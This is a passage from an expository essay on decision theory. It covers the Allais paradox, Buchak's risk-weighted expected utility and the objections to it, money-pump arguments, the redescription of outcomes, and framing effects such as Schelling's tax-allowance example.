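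| Broke the principle (60 people) | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

The number of people with violations barely changed, from 60 to 61, or about 41% both times. The first violations were split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, but afterwards 50 people showed the Allais pattern and only 11 showed the reverse.

These results conflict less with Nielsen and Rehbeck's than the totals suggest. Among people who had broken the principle, 53% followed it in the paid repeat, compared with 34% who changed their choices in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. The total stayed the same because 33 people who had followed the principle broke it after reading Allais's argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck only showed people conflicts between their own choices and a rule they had endorsed, so nobody who already followed the rule had a reason to abandon it.

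The form of the explanation may matter too. Most people will agree that a shared result should make no difference when this is stated as an abstract rule. In the Osnabrück experiment, participants saw what the principle implied for two particular choices, which made its drawbacks easier to notice. A concrete explanation is also easier to understand, and people who keep violating the principle because they don't understand it haven't rejected it.

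The 50 to 11 split is weak evidence that Allais's argument is the better one. Nobody read a defence of the reverse pattern, so people were unlikely to stick with it, and more people read Allais's argument than Savage's. The experiment also had no group that chose again without reading anything, and people often change their answers for no clear reason. Still, 17 people made the Allais choices both before and after reading Savage's argument. Only some people seem to regard these choices as mistakes once they see the principle.

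The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues that philosophical debate alone should decide what is rational, because a standard based on people's behaviour could not reveal their errors. If he is right, opinion is the wrong test of the Allais choices, and their defenders need a general rule that recommends those choices and that a consistent agent could follow.

### Buchak's rule

Lara Buchak proposed such a rule in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Pettigrew (2014), in *Buchak on risk and rationality*, introduces it by rewriting expected utility. Put the possible utilities in order from the lowest, u₁, to the highest, uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The agent is sure of at least u₁, has a probability P₂ of improving on it by u₂ − u₁, and so on. Expected utility is the lowest utility plus each possible improvement multiplied by its probability. Buchak's risk-weighted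 expected utility first passes each of these probabilities through a risk function r:

REU(L) = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function r is continuous and increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p for every probability between 0 and 1, the agent gives less weight to possible improvements on the worst result and is therefore cautious. Suppose an agent's utility is linear in money and its risk function squares each probability. A coin toss that pays 100 pounds or nothing is worth only 0.5² × 100 = 25 pounds to it, so it prefers a sure 50 pounds even though it values the second 50 pounds as much as the first.

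Suppose that the three prizes in Allais's problem have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that r(p) = p². Thoma and Weisberg (2017) set out this example from Buchak's book in *Risk writ large*. The table gives each lottery's value under both rules, using the earlier labels.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: middle prize for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 10% top prize, 89% middle prize, 1% nothing | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
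| C: 11% middle prize, 89% nothing | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D: 10% top prize, 90% nothing | 0.20 | 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.0200 |

An expected utility maximiser with these utilities chooses B and D. Buchak's agent chooses A and D, which is the Allais pattern. Its utilities are the same in both choices, it knows them exactly, and it makes no mistake about the probabilities.

The preference reverses because a one-point drop in probability matters more at 100% than at 11%. In each choice, the riskier lottery lowers the chance of winning at least the middle prize by one point and adds a 10% chance of the top prize. The added chance raises the lottery's value by 0.10² = 0.01 both times. A fall from 100% to 99% lowers the value by 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, which is more than 0.01, while a fall from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021.

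The example doesn't depend on a precise choice of utilities. If winning nothing has utility 0 and the middle prize has utility 1, an agent that squares probabilities will show the Allais pattern whenever the top prize has a utility between 1.21 and 2.99. Below that range it chooses A and C, and above it, B and D.

The formula resembles the 1992 version of prospect theory, which also weights the probability of doing at least as well as each result. But Buchak offers her rule as a standard of rationality, and it has no reference point, so rewording a lottery doesn't affect an agent that follows the rule. *On Risk and Rationality* notes that theories based on gains and losses use reference points that depend on framing, often in ways no one could call rational.

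Buchak defends the rule by arguing that the value of a gamble may depend on features of the whole gamble, such as its worst result and the spread of its results. Two people may agree on the value and probability of every prize but still differ in how much of a guarantee they would give up for a chance of something better. The rule also never recommends an option that is worse in some state of the world and no better in any other. Richard Pettigrew defends expected utility theory in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, arguing that it can accommodate all the same preferences.

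### Do people who make the Allais choices follow this rule?

Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* discusses another explanation of the pattern, from the philosopher James Joyce. When a problem includes a guaranteed prize, people may regard that prize as theirs, so they see the 1% chance of getting nothing as a loss. In the second choice they have no guaranteed prize to lose. Loss aversion would then produce the Allais pattern without any special attitude to risk. Joyce and Buchak agree that it would be irrational to let the description of a problem set the reference point in this way.

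Both causes may operate. Buchak cites a 2003 experiment in which Adam Oliver gave 38 people a version of the Allais problem about health and asked them to explain their answers. Fourteen showed the Allais pattern, and seven of them gave reasons for both choices. Two people's reasons fitted Buchak's rule, two fitted a shifting reference point, and three combined both. Seven people are too few to estimate how common each motive is, but their answers illustrate how the same pair of choices could come from a settled attitude to risk in one person and a framing effect in another, so the choices alone cannot show whether someone has made a mistake.

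### Is a million dollars ever a sure thing?

Thoma and Weisberg object that Buchak's rule explains the Allais choices only if money is the final outcome, which it isn't. Even the "certain" million is a gamble, because a person who receives it may still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or live happily for decades.

An expected utility maximiser can replace any part of a gamble with its expected utility without changing the value of the whole, but under Buchak's rule a similar replacement can change it. Thoma and Weisberg consider a gamble with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2. With squared probabilities, it is worth (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If the two lower results are treated as a single gamble, that gamble is worth (1/2)² = 1/4 on its own. The whole gamble then appears to offer a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, and its value falls to 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. To avoid such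 discrepancies, Buchak requires the agent to apply the rule only to final outcomes, which specify everything the agent cares about.

Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, with means of 0, 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A million dollars thus improved a life by five standard deviations on average. With squared probabilities, the rule now ranked B above A (0.900 against 0.887) and D above C (−0.073 against −0.079). An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would make the same choices. A had been attractive because it carried no risk, and it loses most of that advantage once every option carries the ordinary risks of life.

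None of the tested risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ, with exponents from 1 to 10, produced the Allais pattern. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 did, but an agent would then have to be practically certain that no run of bad luck could cancel out the benefit of a million dollars. Even an exponent of 2 is extreme by ordinary standards, since an agent with linear utility would turn down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 299. A pattern as common as Allais's should not require such unusual combinations of beliefs and attitudes to risk.

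Buchak's first reply is that the model needs more realistic assumptions. Five million dollars may be worth less than twice as much as one million, and a million dollars may greatly reduce the chance of a very bad life without making good lives any more alike. Buchak gave the prizes average utilities of 0, 1 and 1.3 and used skewed distributions, with a long tail of bad luck for the rich and a long tail of good luck for everyone else. Squared probabilities produced the Allais pattern with a spread of up to 0.17. But the new utilities are also rather special. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, five million dollars is worth 1.3 times as much as one million only to someone who starts with about 5,000 dollars.

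Buchak also replies that people should accept a thought experiment as stated. Someone who proposes to jump in front of the runaway trolley has not accepted the question, and neither has someone who worries about lawsuits in Allais's problem. People who explain their Allais choices usually say that the first option risks nothing. This reasoning is sound, and the rule captures it, if the prizes really are final outcomes, but if the prizes are gambles, people have misapplied valid reasoning.

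Under this second reply, the rule survives but no longer defends many of the people it was meant to defend. An agent whose utilities are stipulated to belong to final outcomes, like the one in the table above, can make the Allais choices consistently, but someone choosing between actual sums of money may be making a mistake even by Buchak's standard. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue that both replies have technical and philosophical problems.

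A defender of the rule could instead let agents decide how finely to divide the outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg reply that the rule's advice would then depend heavily on framing. The same gamble would be worth 5/9 to an agent that considered three results separately and 4/9 to one that had grouped two of them. Buchak's agent can therefore ignore wording only if it breaks every description down into the same final outcomes, which is far more work than an expected utility maximiser has to do.

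### The money pump

Giving up the sure-thing principle may have a more direct cost. In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) argues that it can lead an agent to follow a plan even though another available plan has a better outcome in every possible state of the world. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a simple case in *The Allais Paradox* (2008). It starts from two choices:

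- 24,000 dollars for certain (1A), or a 33/34 chance of 27,000 (1B)
- a 34% chance of 24,000 dollars (2A), or a 33% chance of 27,000 (2B)

Suppose an agent prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A, and will pay a penny to get what it prefers. At noon, a trader rolls a hundred-sided die. If the result is above 34, the game ends with no prize. Otherwise, the trader looks at a switch five minutes later. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B pays $27,000 with probability 33/34.

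The switch starts at A. Before noon, setting A amounts to a 34% chance of 24,000 dollars and setting B to a 33% chance of 27,000, so the agent pays a penny to move the switch to B. The die then shows 12, so the agent faces a choice between 24,000 dollars for certain and a 33/34 chance of 27,000. It pays another penny to move the switch back to A and is now two cents poorer. If the die had shown a number above 34, the agent would have lost one cent. In either case, the agent would have done better to leave the switch at A.

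A single round is enough to leave the agent worse off than it needed to be, though some readers objected that the loss matters only if the game is repeated. The argument is still compatible with caution. In a follow-up essay, *Allais Malaise* (2008), Yudkowsky stresses that either choice can be reasonable on its own. For example, a person who needs 24,000 dollars for an operation should take 1A and 2A. Only the combination of 1A and 2B exposes an agent to the trade.

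Yudkowsky's numbers form a common-ratio problem, and a trader could not use them to exploit the agent that squares probabilities. If winning nothing has utility 0, the 34% chance of continuing multiplies the value of both settings by 0.34², so the agent ranks them the same way before and after the die. But a trader could exploit the same agent with Allais's original lotteries. Suppose the agent holds B, and the trader will draw one of Savage's 100 tickets. Before the draw, the agent pays a small fee to exchange B for A. If the ticket is between 1 and 11, the agent now has 100 million francs for certain and could instead have a 10/11 chance of 500 million. That gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 to it, compared with 1 for the sure prize, so it pays again to switch back to B. If the ticket is between 12 and 100, A and B pay the same, and the agent has wasted its first fee.

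Changing the risk function would not remove the problem. Once the agent knows that the ticket is between 1 and 11, preferring the sure 100 million conflicts with its earlier choice of D over C, and preferring the gamble conflicts with its choice of A over B.

### Planning ahead

The agent loses money in these examples because it never looks ahead. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked why anyone would pay to move the switch to B before noon, knowing they would pay to move it back. In *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, Briggs (2015) distinguishes three ways of making a series of choices. A naive agent takes whichever step looks best at the moment. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes the best step given those choices. A resolute agent settles on the best plan at the start and keeps to it.

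A sophisticated agent avoids both trades above, but a trader can still exploit it. The agent that squares probabilities wants A before the draw. It knows that if it learns the ticket is between 1 and 11, it will exchange the sure prize for the gamble and so end up with B. It will therefore pay a small fee to learn nothing about the ticket until the exchange is closed. Whatever the ticket, it would have done better to keep its money, learn the result and hold on to A.

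Buchak replies that this better course is not available to a sophisticated agent. The agent can choose only its present action, not a whole sequence, and it correctly predicts that if it refused to pay, it would end up with B instead of A. It likes B less than A minus the fee. Briggs considers it a drawback of the theory that a series of steps it approves can add up to a dominated plan.

No trader can exploit a resolute agent in this way. It chooses A before the draw and keeps the 100 million if the ticket is between 1 and 11. But it must then turn down a gamble it would take if it were facing the same choice for the first time. It turns the gamble down because A was the better plan before the draw, when it could have received any of the 100 tickets.

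Samuelson and Allais had already disagreed about this in Paris. Samuelson argued that a prize the agent can no longer receive should not affect its preference, so its preference after a draw should also settle its choice before the draw. According to Mongin, Allais replied that reasoning from after the draw leaves out how the chances combine beforehand. The economist Mark Machina developed a related defence in 1989, arguing that an agent that has borne a risk need not evaluate its remaining options as though the risk had never existed.

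Planning also answers an argument about passing up free money. Buchak discusses Jacob, an imaginary man with utility linear in money who squares probabilities. One bookmaker will sell him a bet for 10 cents that pays a dollar if an event with a probability of 0.3 occurs. Another will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Jacob won't buy the bet because it is worth only 0.3² dollars, or 9 cents, to him. He wants at least 51 cents to sell it because he might then have to pay out a dollar. If he considers each offer separately, he refuses both and misses a certain profit of 40 cents. If he plans for both together, he accepts them.

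If Jacob knows that both offers are coming, he can see that together they carry no risk, and he plans to accept them. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he may refuse the first and miss the profit, but he never knowingly turns down free money. Buchak concludes that the value of a bet depends on what else the agent owns and expects to be offered. Buchak had acknowledged in an earlier reply to Briggs and Pettigrew that the theory has some drawbacks. One, which Briggs stresses, is that its followers can't simplify decisions by valuing each bet once and adding up the results.

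### What the pump assumes

Yudkowsky's pump works only if all of these are true:

- The agent pays for any exchange it prefers at the time, without considering what it will do next.
- After the die, it judges the remaining options as if it had never faced the earlier risk.
- Before the die, it multiplies the chances across the two stages and treats the game as a single lottery.
- Winning 24,000 dollars is the same outcome however the agent came to win it.

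A sophisticated agent doesn't meet the first condition, and a resolute agent doesn't meet the second. An agent may not meet the last if it values the feeling of certainty for its own sake. Yudkowsky accepts that someone who cares most about feeling good about a decision should choose whatever feels good, but he advises anyone who cares more about the stakes to use decision theory.

Many people would avoid the money pump because they do not meet the third condition. In Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game, most participants chose the sure 3,000 in advance. Such people would already want setting A before noon, so the trader would never collect the first penny.

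They could still lose money through a different trade. Suppose someone prefers the sure 3,000 in the two-stage game, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000 when the probabilities are multiplied out. They start with the 20% chance of 4,000. A trader describes it as a two-stage game, and they pay to replace the risky second stage with the sure 3,000. The trader then multiplies out the probabilities and describes the result as a 25% chance of 3,000, and they pay to exchange it for a 20% chance of 4,000. The trader can repeat this without playing out any lottery, for as long as the person doesn't notice that the descriptions refer to the same lotteries.

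## Can a difference in description count as a difference in outcome?

Sometimes a new description reveals a real difference between two outcomes that a theorist had treated as one. The proof that no utility function can reproduce the Allais pattern assumes that winning nothing is the same outcome in every lottery. But a person who wins nothing after turning down a certain 100 million francs may feel much worse than one who wins nothing in a lottery that probably wouldn't have paid anyway. If these are different outcomes, the Allais choices can maximise expected utility. It is hard to allow this without also excusing everyone who answers the two versions of the disease problem differently.

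### Two ways of winning nothing

Redescription splits an outcome into finer outcomes so that an apparent inconsistency disappears. In Allais's problem, let plain nothing have utility 0, 100 million francs utility 1 and 500 million utility t. Let nothing after turning down a certain 100 million have utility −d, where d measures regret. Only lottery B can lead to this last outcome, so the agent prefers A to B when

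1 > 0.10t + 0.89 − 0.01d

So d must be greater than 10t − 11. The agent prefers D to C when 0.10t is greater than 0.11, so t must be greater than 1.1. An agent with t = 1.2 and d = 1.5 meets both conditions. It values A at 1, B at 0.995, C at 0.11 and D at 0.12.

The regret usually has to be severe. It must take away more utility than winning 100 million francs would add if t is 1.2, and more than nine times as much if t is 2.

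Further choices can test whether regret is the explanation. In Savage's version with numbered tickets, ticket 1 pays nothing under both B and D, and 100 million under both A and C. Suppose the organisers announce the winning number. A person who chose D and sees ticket 1 come up knows that C would have paid 100 million. This regret lowers the value of D by 0.01d, just as it does for B, so the two choices must again agree. Someone who regrets missed winnings may therefore make the Allais choices when the number stays secret, but not when the organisers announce it. Someone who makes them either way must have another reason, such as a particular regret at having given up certainty.

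### The price of splitting freely

The formula for expected utility does not limit how finely a theorist may divide the outcomes. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee, coffee over milk, and milk over tea. These choices violate transitivity. But a theorist can count "tea when the alternative was coffee" and "tea when the alternative was milk" as different outcomes, and do the same for the other drinks. There are then six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice. If the three that the person picks have utility 1 and the three they turn down have utility 0, the person maximises utility every time.

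A theorist can make any framing effect consistent with expected utility theory by counting different descriptions of an outcome as different outcomes, such as "200 survivors, described as saved" and "200 survivors, described as what remains after 400 deaths". The theory is then compatible with every pattern of choices. It also makes no predictions, because a choice between tea and coffee no longer gives any information about how the person would choose between tea and milk. Engineers face a similar problem, since adding enough information to an artificial agent's state can make almost any behaviour optimal under some reward function.

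The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses this rule alongside Johan Gustafsson's 2022 variant, which treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between receiving one for certain and receiving the other for certain. Either rule would probably allow the split in Allais's problem, since it is reasonable to want to avoid bitter regret. Neither would allow it in the disease problem if the two wordings describe the same deaths.

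These rules require a judgement about which preferences are reasonable before anyone can check whether a person's preferences are consistent. Modern decision theorists had hoped to avoid such judgements and, as Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1981, made coherence their only criterion of rationality so that they would not have to justify values. Under Broome's rule, two theorists who agree on all the axioms may still disagree about the Allais choices because they disagree about regret.

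Schwarz rejects both limits. Even if rationality requires indifference between two outcomes, an agent could irrationally prefer one of them. For example, someone might want banknotes with even serial numbers for no reason. A theory that treats all banknotes of the same value as one outcome cannot represent this preference or predict what the person will do. This is a good objection to using Broome's rule to describe people, but it has less force when the aim is to judge their choices, because a critic can list the two kinds of banknote as separate outcomes and then object to the preference itself.

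At the other extreme, Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin argue against all redescription of outcomes. That would keep the theory strict, but it would leave out regret even in people who plainly feel it.

### Redescribing Buchak's agent

Pettigrew defends expected utility against Buchak's rule by redescribing outcomes. He holds that an agent's preferences should follow its estimates of how valuable each option's outcome will be, and that these estimates should be expectations. Buchak's agent seems to violate this requirement, but Pettigrew's blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* shows how to reinterpret the same agent as an expected utility maximiser that distinguishes outcomes more finely.

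The method starts by rewriting risk-weighted expected utility as a sum over the possible results:

REU(L) = p₁s₁u₁ + p₂s₂u₂ + … + pₙsₙuₙ

sᵢ = [r(probability of at least uᵢ) − r(probability of more than uᵢ)] / pᵢ

Each term is the product of a probability p, a factor s that reflects the agent's attitude to risk, and a utility u. Buchak in effect groups s with p, so the agent gives each prize a weight that may differ from its probability. Pettigrew groups s with u. The weight is then the ordinary probability, but the utility of a prize depends on which lottery it came from.

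The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the agent squares probabilities and the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 when received for certain. Winning nothing has utility 0 in every lottery, so the table omits it.

| Prize and lottery | Probability | Factor s | Utility of the prize from this lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million from A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 million from B | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
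| 500 million from B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 million from C | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 500 million from D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The expected utility of B is 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.99, less than A's 1. For D it is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020, more than C's 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.012. An expected utility maximiser with these finer utilities therefore chooses A and D. Pettigrew finds the factors psychologically plausible. A cautious agent that receives a lottery's lowest prize values it more than the same prize given as a plain gift, because it was sure of getting at least that much and also had a chance of more. It values the highest prize less because it knows it was lucky to get it.

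In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak had already objected to this kind of redescription. If every outcome includes the option that produced it, no outcome belongs to more than one option, so an agent's choices reveal almost nothing about its utilities or its beliefs. Pettigrew's version avoids this problem because the formula for s ties the utility of a prize in every lottery to its utility when received for certain. The agent's preferences then determine its probabilities uniquely. They also determine its utilities uniquely, given a choice of zero and unit for the prizes received for certain.

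Buchak also argues that decision theory is about choosing means to ends. An agent should value the ends and then work out what the means are worth, whereas "100 million francs from lottery B" mixes an end with a means. Pettigrew replies that people often care how an outcome comes about, and cites Bernard Williams's view that it is neither irrational nor immoral to mind a death more when one has caused it. A defender of Buchak could accept this about killing but not about lottery prizes, but Pettigrew sees no reason to treat the two differently. In both cases, the agent starts with the value of the result alone and adjusts it for how the result came about.

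However, the finer utilities are hard to accept as a description of what the agent wants. In the table, winning 500 million francs from B has a lower utility than winning 100 million from B, though the agent would be glad to see B's top prize increased. The order of these numbers even depends on the arbitrary zero of the original scale. Adding 10 to the utilities of the three prizes changes none of the agent's choices, but winning nothing from B then has a utility of 19.9, winning 100 million has 11.99 and winning 500 million has 1.2. The averages remain correct, but the separate numbers do not measure how pleased the agent would be with each prize.

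Buchak maintains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that expected utility theory cannot capture the preferences of agents that follow the risk-weighted rule. Buchak and Pettigrew predict the same choices, so their disagreement is about what goes on inside the agent. Buchak thinks an agent that knows the utility of each sum of money knows all its utilities and also has an attitude to risk. Pettigrew thinks the agent must also know how much it values each sum as the result of each lottery before it knows all its utilities.

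### Valuing the chances themselves

In *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley propose a more natural way to divide outcomes, suggesting that people care about chances as well as prizes. Their theory extends that of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an agent assigns degrees of desirability to propositions. These can include propositions about chances, such as "the chance of winning 100 million francs is 11%". A lottery is a set of such propositions that are all true together. Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which the desirability of a lottery rises in direct proportion to each chance.

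An agent without this restriction can make the Allais choices. It may care more about reducing the chance of getting nothing from 1% to 0% than about reducing it from 90% to 89%, and this preference is part of what it wants.

Stefánsson and Bradley share Buchak's complaint that a utility curve for money mixes up two attitudes. In an example they take from Bengt Hansson, a professional gambler owns one copy of a favourite book and refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that the gambler dislikes risk. The gambler replies that second and third copies are almost worthless, so the bet risks a real loss for hardly any gain. Another owner might refuse the same bet because they dislike gambling, but standard theory gives both owners the same curve.

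Buchak says that the risk function represents neither beliefs nor desires. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that an attitude to risk is a desire about how chances are distributed. They point out that desires are usually defined as attitudes we try to make the world fit, and that a cautious person tries to make the world fit their attitude to risk, for instance by hedging bets.

This also helps with a puzzle that Buchak's rule does not address. One coin is known to be fair. Another has either two heads or two tails, but the bettor doesn't know which. Most people think heads is equally likely on both coins but would pay more to bet on heads with the first. In Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, the first bet is certain to give a one-half chance of winning, while the second gives a chance of either one or zero. An agent that values an assured half-chance of the prize at more than half the prize will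 prefer the first bet.

Chances might matter in themselves. Suppose a doctor has one kidney to transplant and two patients with an equal claim to it. If the doctor tosses a coin, the loser gets no kidney but has had a fair chance of one, which they would not have had if the doctor had simply picked the other patient. Many people think this difference matters.

Valuing chances doesn't justify answering the two versions of the disease problem differently. If the two wordings give the same chance of each number of deaths, an agent that cares about deaths and chances must still treat them alike. Under this proposal, preferences can violate independence but must still satisfy description invariance.

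### Can someone knowingly prefer one description?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that even description invariance is not always a requirement of rationality. He has in mind people who know that two descriptions refer to the same act but still value it differently under each. Such a person prefers the act under one description to some alternative, but prefers that alternative to the act under the other description. Bermúdez calls these preferences "quasi-cyclical" because they would form a circle if the person ignored the descriptions.

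His main example is Agamemnon, the commander in Aeschylus's play whose fleet cannot sail for Troy until he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Similarly, Shakespeare's Macbeth would rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution, but he would rather honour his duties to King Duncan, as kinsman and host, than murder him. Macbeth knows that he can take the throne only by murdering Duncan, and that honouring his duties means backing away.

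Bermúdez argues that people prefer things for reasons, and that different descriptions make different reasons visible. Someone facing a complex decision ought to consider all the reasons that bear on it, which may mean looking at the same act in several ways and forming a different preference each time. He thinks these preferences are rational because they come from a rational process. He doesn't extend this defence to people in framing experiments, who typically fail to notice that the options are equivalent and change their minds when someone points it out.

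Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, one of the twenty-seven commentaries published with his article, argue that he confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that obeying the goddess is worth +6 to Agamemnon, his daughter's death is worth −10, and failing his ships and people is worth −5. The sacrifice looks better than failing the fleet if he thinks only of obedience (+6 against −5), and worse if he thinks only of his daughter (−10 against −5). But he has only one preference between the two acts, and an ordinary trade-off determines it. The sacrifice as a whole is worth −4, which is better than −5, so he should go through with it. If his daughter's death were worth −12, the total would be −6 and he should refuse.

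In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau reads Agamemnon's two statements as preferences that hold when other things are equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea may still choose tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced. Likewise, Agamemnon can truly say that, other things being equal, he would rather fail his fleet than kill his daughter, and still conclude that he must kill her when a goddess demands it.

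Lau responds similarly to Bermúdez's account of self-control, in which a person tempted by a small immediate reward resists by thinking of the larger, later one as "having successfully resisted". Lau objects that if resisting temptation has value, that value was always part of the later reward, and the person had overlooked it. Lau accepts that a way of thinking can affect what happens, because some projects may succeed only if people approach them with the right mindset. But then the choice is between the project with that mindset and the project without it, and these are different outcomes however they are described.

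Agamemnon may have no fixed rate at which he trades obedience against his daughter's life. In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie think such gaps in a person's ranking of options allow framing effects to be rational. They point out that description invariance is a sound requirement only if the descriptions convey the same information and the agent has a complete ranking of the options. They distinguish two kinds of gap. A person's values may be imprecise, as when a mug seems worth somewhere between 5 and 10 dollars. Or their values may conflict, as when Jean-Paul Sartre's student must choose between caring for his mother and fighting the Nazis. His duties as a son favor staying with her, his duties as a citizen favor fighting, and he has no higher principle to settle the matter.

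In either case, wording can change the choice without making it worse. Sher and McKenzie add that repeated choices raise further difficulties, and that decision theory offers little guidance on how people should reconcile conflicting values.

The incomplete-preferences reply is the largest concession to Bermúdez and also the most convincing reply for tragic cases, where it seems wrong to assume an exchange rate. But it doesn't support the claim that a person can rationally hold both preferences as guides to action. Suppose Agamemnon would give up one ship to replace "murdering my daughter" with "failing my people", and another to replace "failing my people" with "following Artemis's will". He knows that murdering his daughter and following Artemis's will are the same act, so the two exchanges would return him to where he started with two ships fewer. If he refuses either exchange, at least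 one of his "preferences" was only a consideration that he had yet to weigh against the others.

### When two sensible choices add up to a bad one

Violating invariance can leave people worse off even by their own standards. The clearest evidence is the earlier pair of decisions, which Tversky and Kahneman first published in 1981. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of 240 dollars (A) over a 25% chance of gaining 1,000 dollars (B). In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing 1,000 dollars (D) over a sure loss of 750 dollars (C).

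Combining a sure amount with a gamble adds that amount to each of the gamble's results. The table gives all four combinations, assuming that B and D depend on separate draws.

| Combination | Combined lottery | Average result | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 25% chance of +$240, 75% chance of −$760 | −$510 | 73% |
| B and C | 25% chance of +$250, 75% chance of −$750 | −$500 | 3% |
| A and C | −$510 for certain | −$510 | about 11% |
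| B and D | 6.25% chance of +$1,000, 37.5% chance of $0, 56.25% chance of −$1,000 | −$500 | about 13% |

If one draw settled both lotteries, choosing B and C would leave a person 10 dollars richer than choosing A and D, whatever the result. So no attitude to risk can justify choosing A and D for someone who wants more money.

People also make this mistake when real money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman divided the amounts by 50 and told another 126 people that one in ten of them would play for real. They added a third decision, with only gains, so that nobody would lose money overall. This time 60% chose A and D, and 6% chose B and C.

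The experiment supports invariance because it shows which of the two frames led people to choose badly. People who consider each decision separately end up with less money than they could have had, and they choose differently as soon as they see the total. By contrast, Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that comparing the two versions of the disease problem shows that the answers conflict, but not which one to give up. They also accept that acting on the first frame that comes to mind can be reasonable when looking for others would take too much effort.

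### Schelling's tax allowance

Moral judgements can also depend on wording. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students whether a tax allowance for having children should be larger for rich parents than for poor ones. Almost all said no. He then pointed out that the tax code could instead treat a family with children as the default and impose a surcharge on childless couples. When he asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich, the students again said no, because the rich could afford to pay more.

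An allowance for parents and a surcharge on the childless are both names for the difference between two tax bills, so judging them differently is inconsistent. In this invented example, the allowance favours the poor.

| Couple | Tax without children | Tax with children | As an allowance | As a surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | $2,000 | $500 | $1,500 off for having children | $1,500 extra for having none |
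| Richer | $20,000 | $19,500 | $500 off for having children | $500 extra for having none |

A person who approves of the allowances will probably be appalled by the surcharges, because the poorer couple now appears to pay three times the penalty the richer couple pays, even though nobody's tax bill has changed. To make the surcharge larger for the rich, the government would have to give rich couples a larger tax saving for having children, which the students had just rejected.

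People who make such decisions professionally respond the same way. Kuehnhanss and Heyndels (2018) put a similar problem to 608 political decision-makers, who gave poorer families a higher premium for having children when the question was about benefits, but gave richer families the higher premium when it was about taxes on the childless. According to a summary in FREE Policy Briefs, at the extreme, a poor family would receive a large premium for its first child under one wording and nothing under the other.

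Concern for the poor can explain both judgements, but it doesn't determine what the difference between the two tax bills should be. Someone who cares about the poor would do better to look at all four tax bills and ask which set is fairest. The words "allowance" and "surcharge" draw attention to only one pair of households at a time.

### How to tell a rewording from a real difference

One workable test is to list everything that would be true if the agent took each option, including the chances, who causes what, and what people will know and feel afterwards. If the two lists are the same, the descriptions differ only in wording, and an agent with a settled preference should not choose differently between them. If the lists differ, anyone who treats the outcomes as different should be able to name the fact that distinguishes them and explain why it is reasonable to care about it, as Broome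 requires. The agent should also give that fact similar weight in other choices. This condition prevents a theorist from inventing a new value for every inconsistency.

| Descriptions | Fact that differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep 900 of 1,000" and "lose 100 of 1,000" | None, if the agent understands both | Rewording |
| Nothing from lottery B and nothing from lottery D | Whether the person gave up a certain fortune | Different outcomes, if the person also avoids such regret elsewhere |
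| No kidney after a coin toss and no kidney after the doctor's choice | Whether the patient had a fair chance | Different outcomes |
| "Following Artemis's will" and "murdering his daughter" | None, since each leaves out part of the same act | Rewording |
| An allowance for parents and a surcharge on the childless | None, if all the tax bills are the same | Rewording |

In a harder case, Tversky and Kahneman asked 183 people to imagine arriving at a theatre to buy a 10-dollar ticket and finding that they had lost a 10-dollar bill. 88% said they would still buy a ticket. Another 200 people imagined that they had already bought a ticket and lost it, and only 46% said they would buy another. Both groups are 10 dollars poorer and have no ticket, and differ only in what they lost. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people add the second ticket to the cost of the first and find 20 dollars too much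 for a play. If the different answers reflect a real preference, a person who has lost the ticket should be willing to pay something to have lost the bill instead. If they wouldn't pay even a cent for that, the difference doesn't matter to them and gives them no reason to miss the play.

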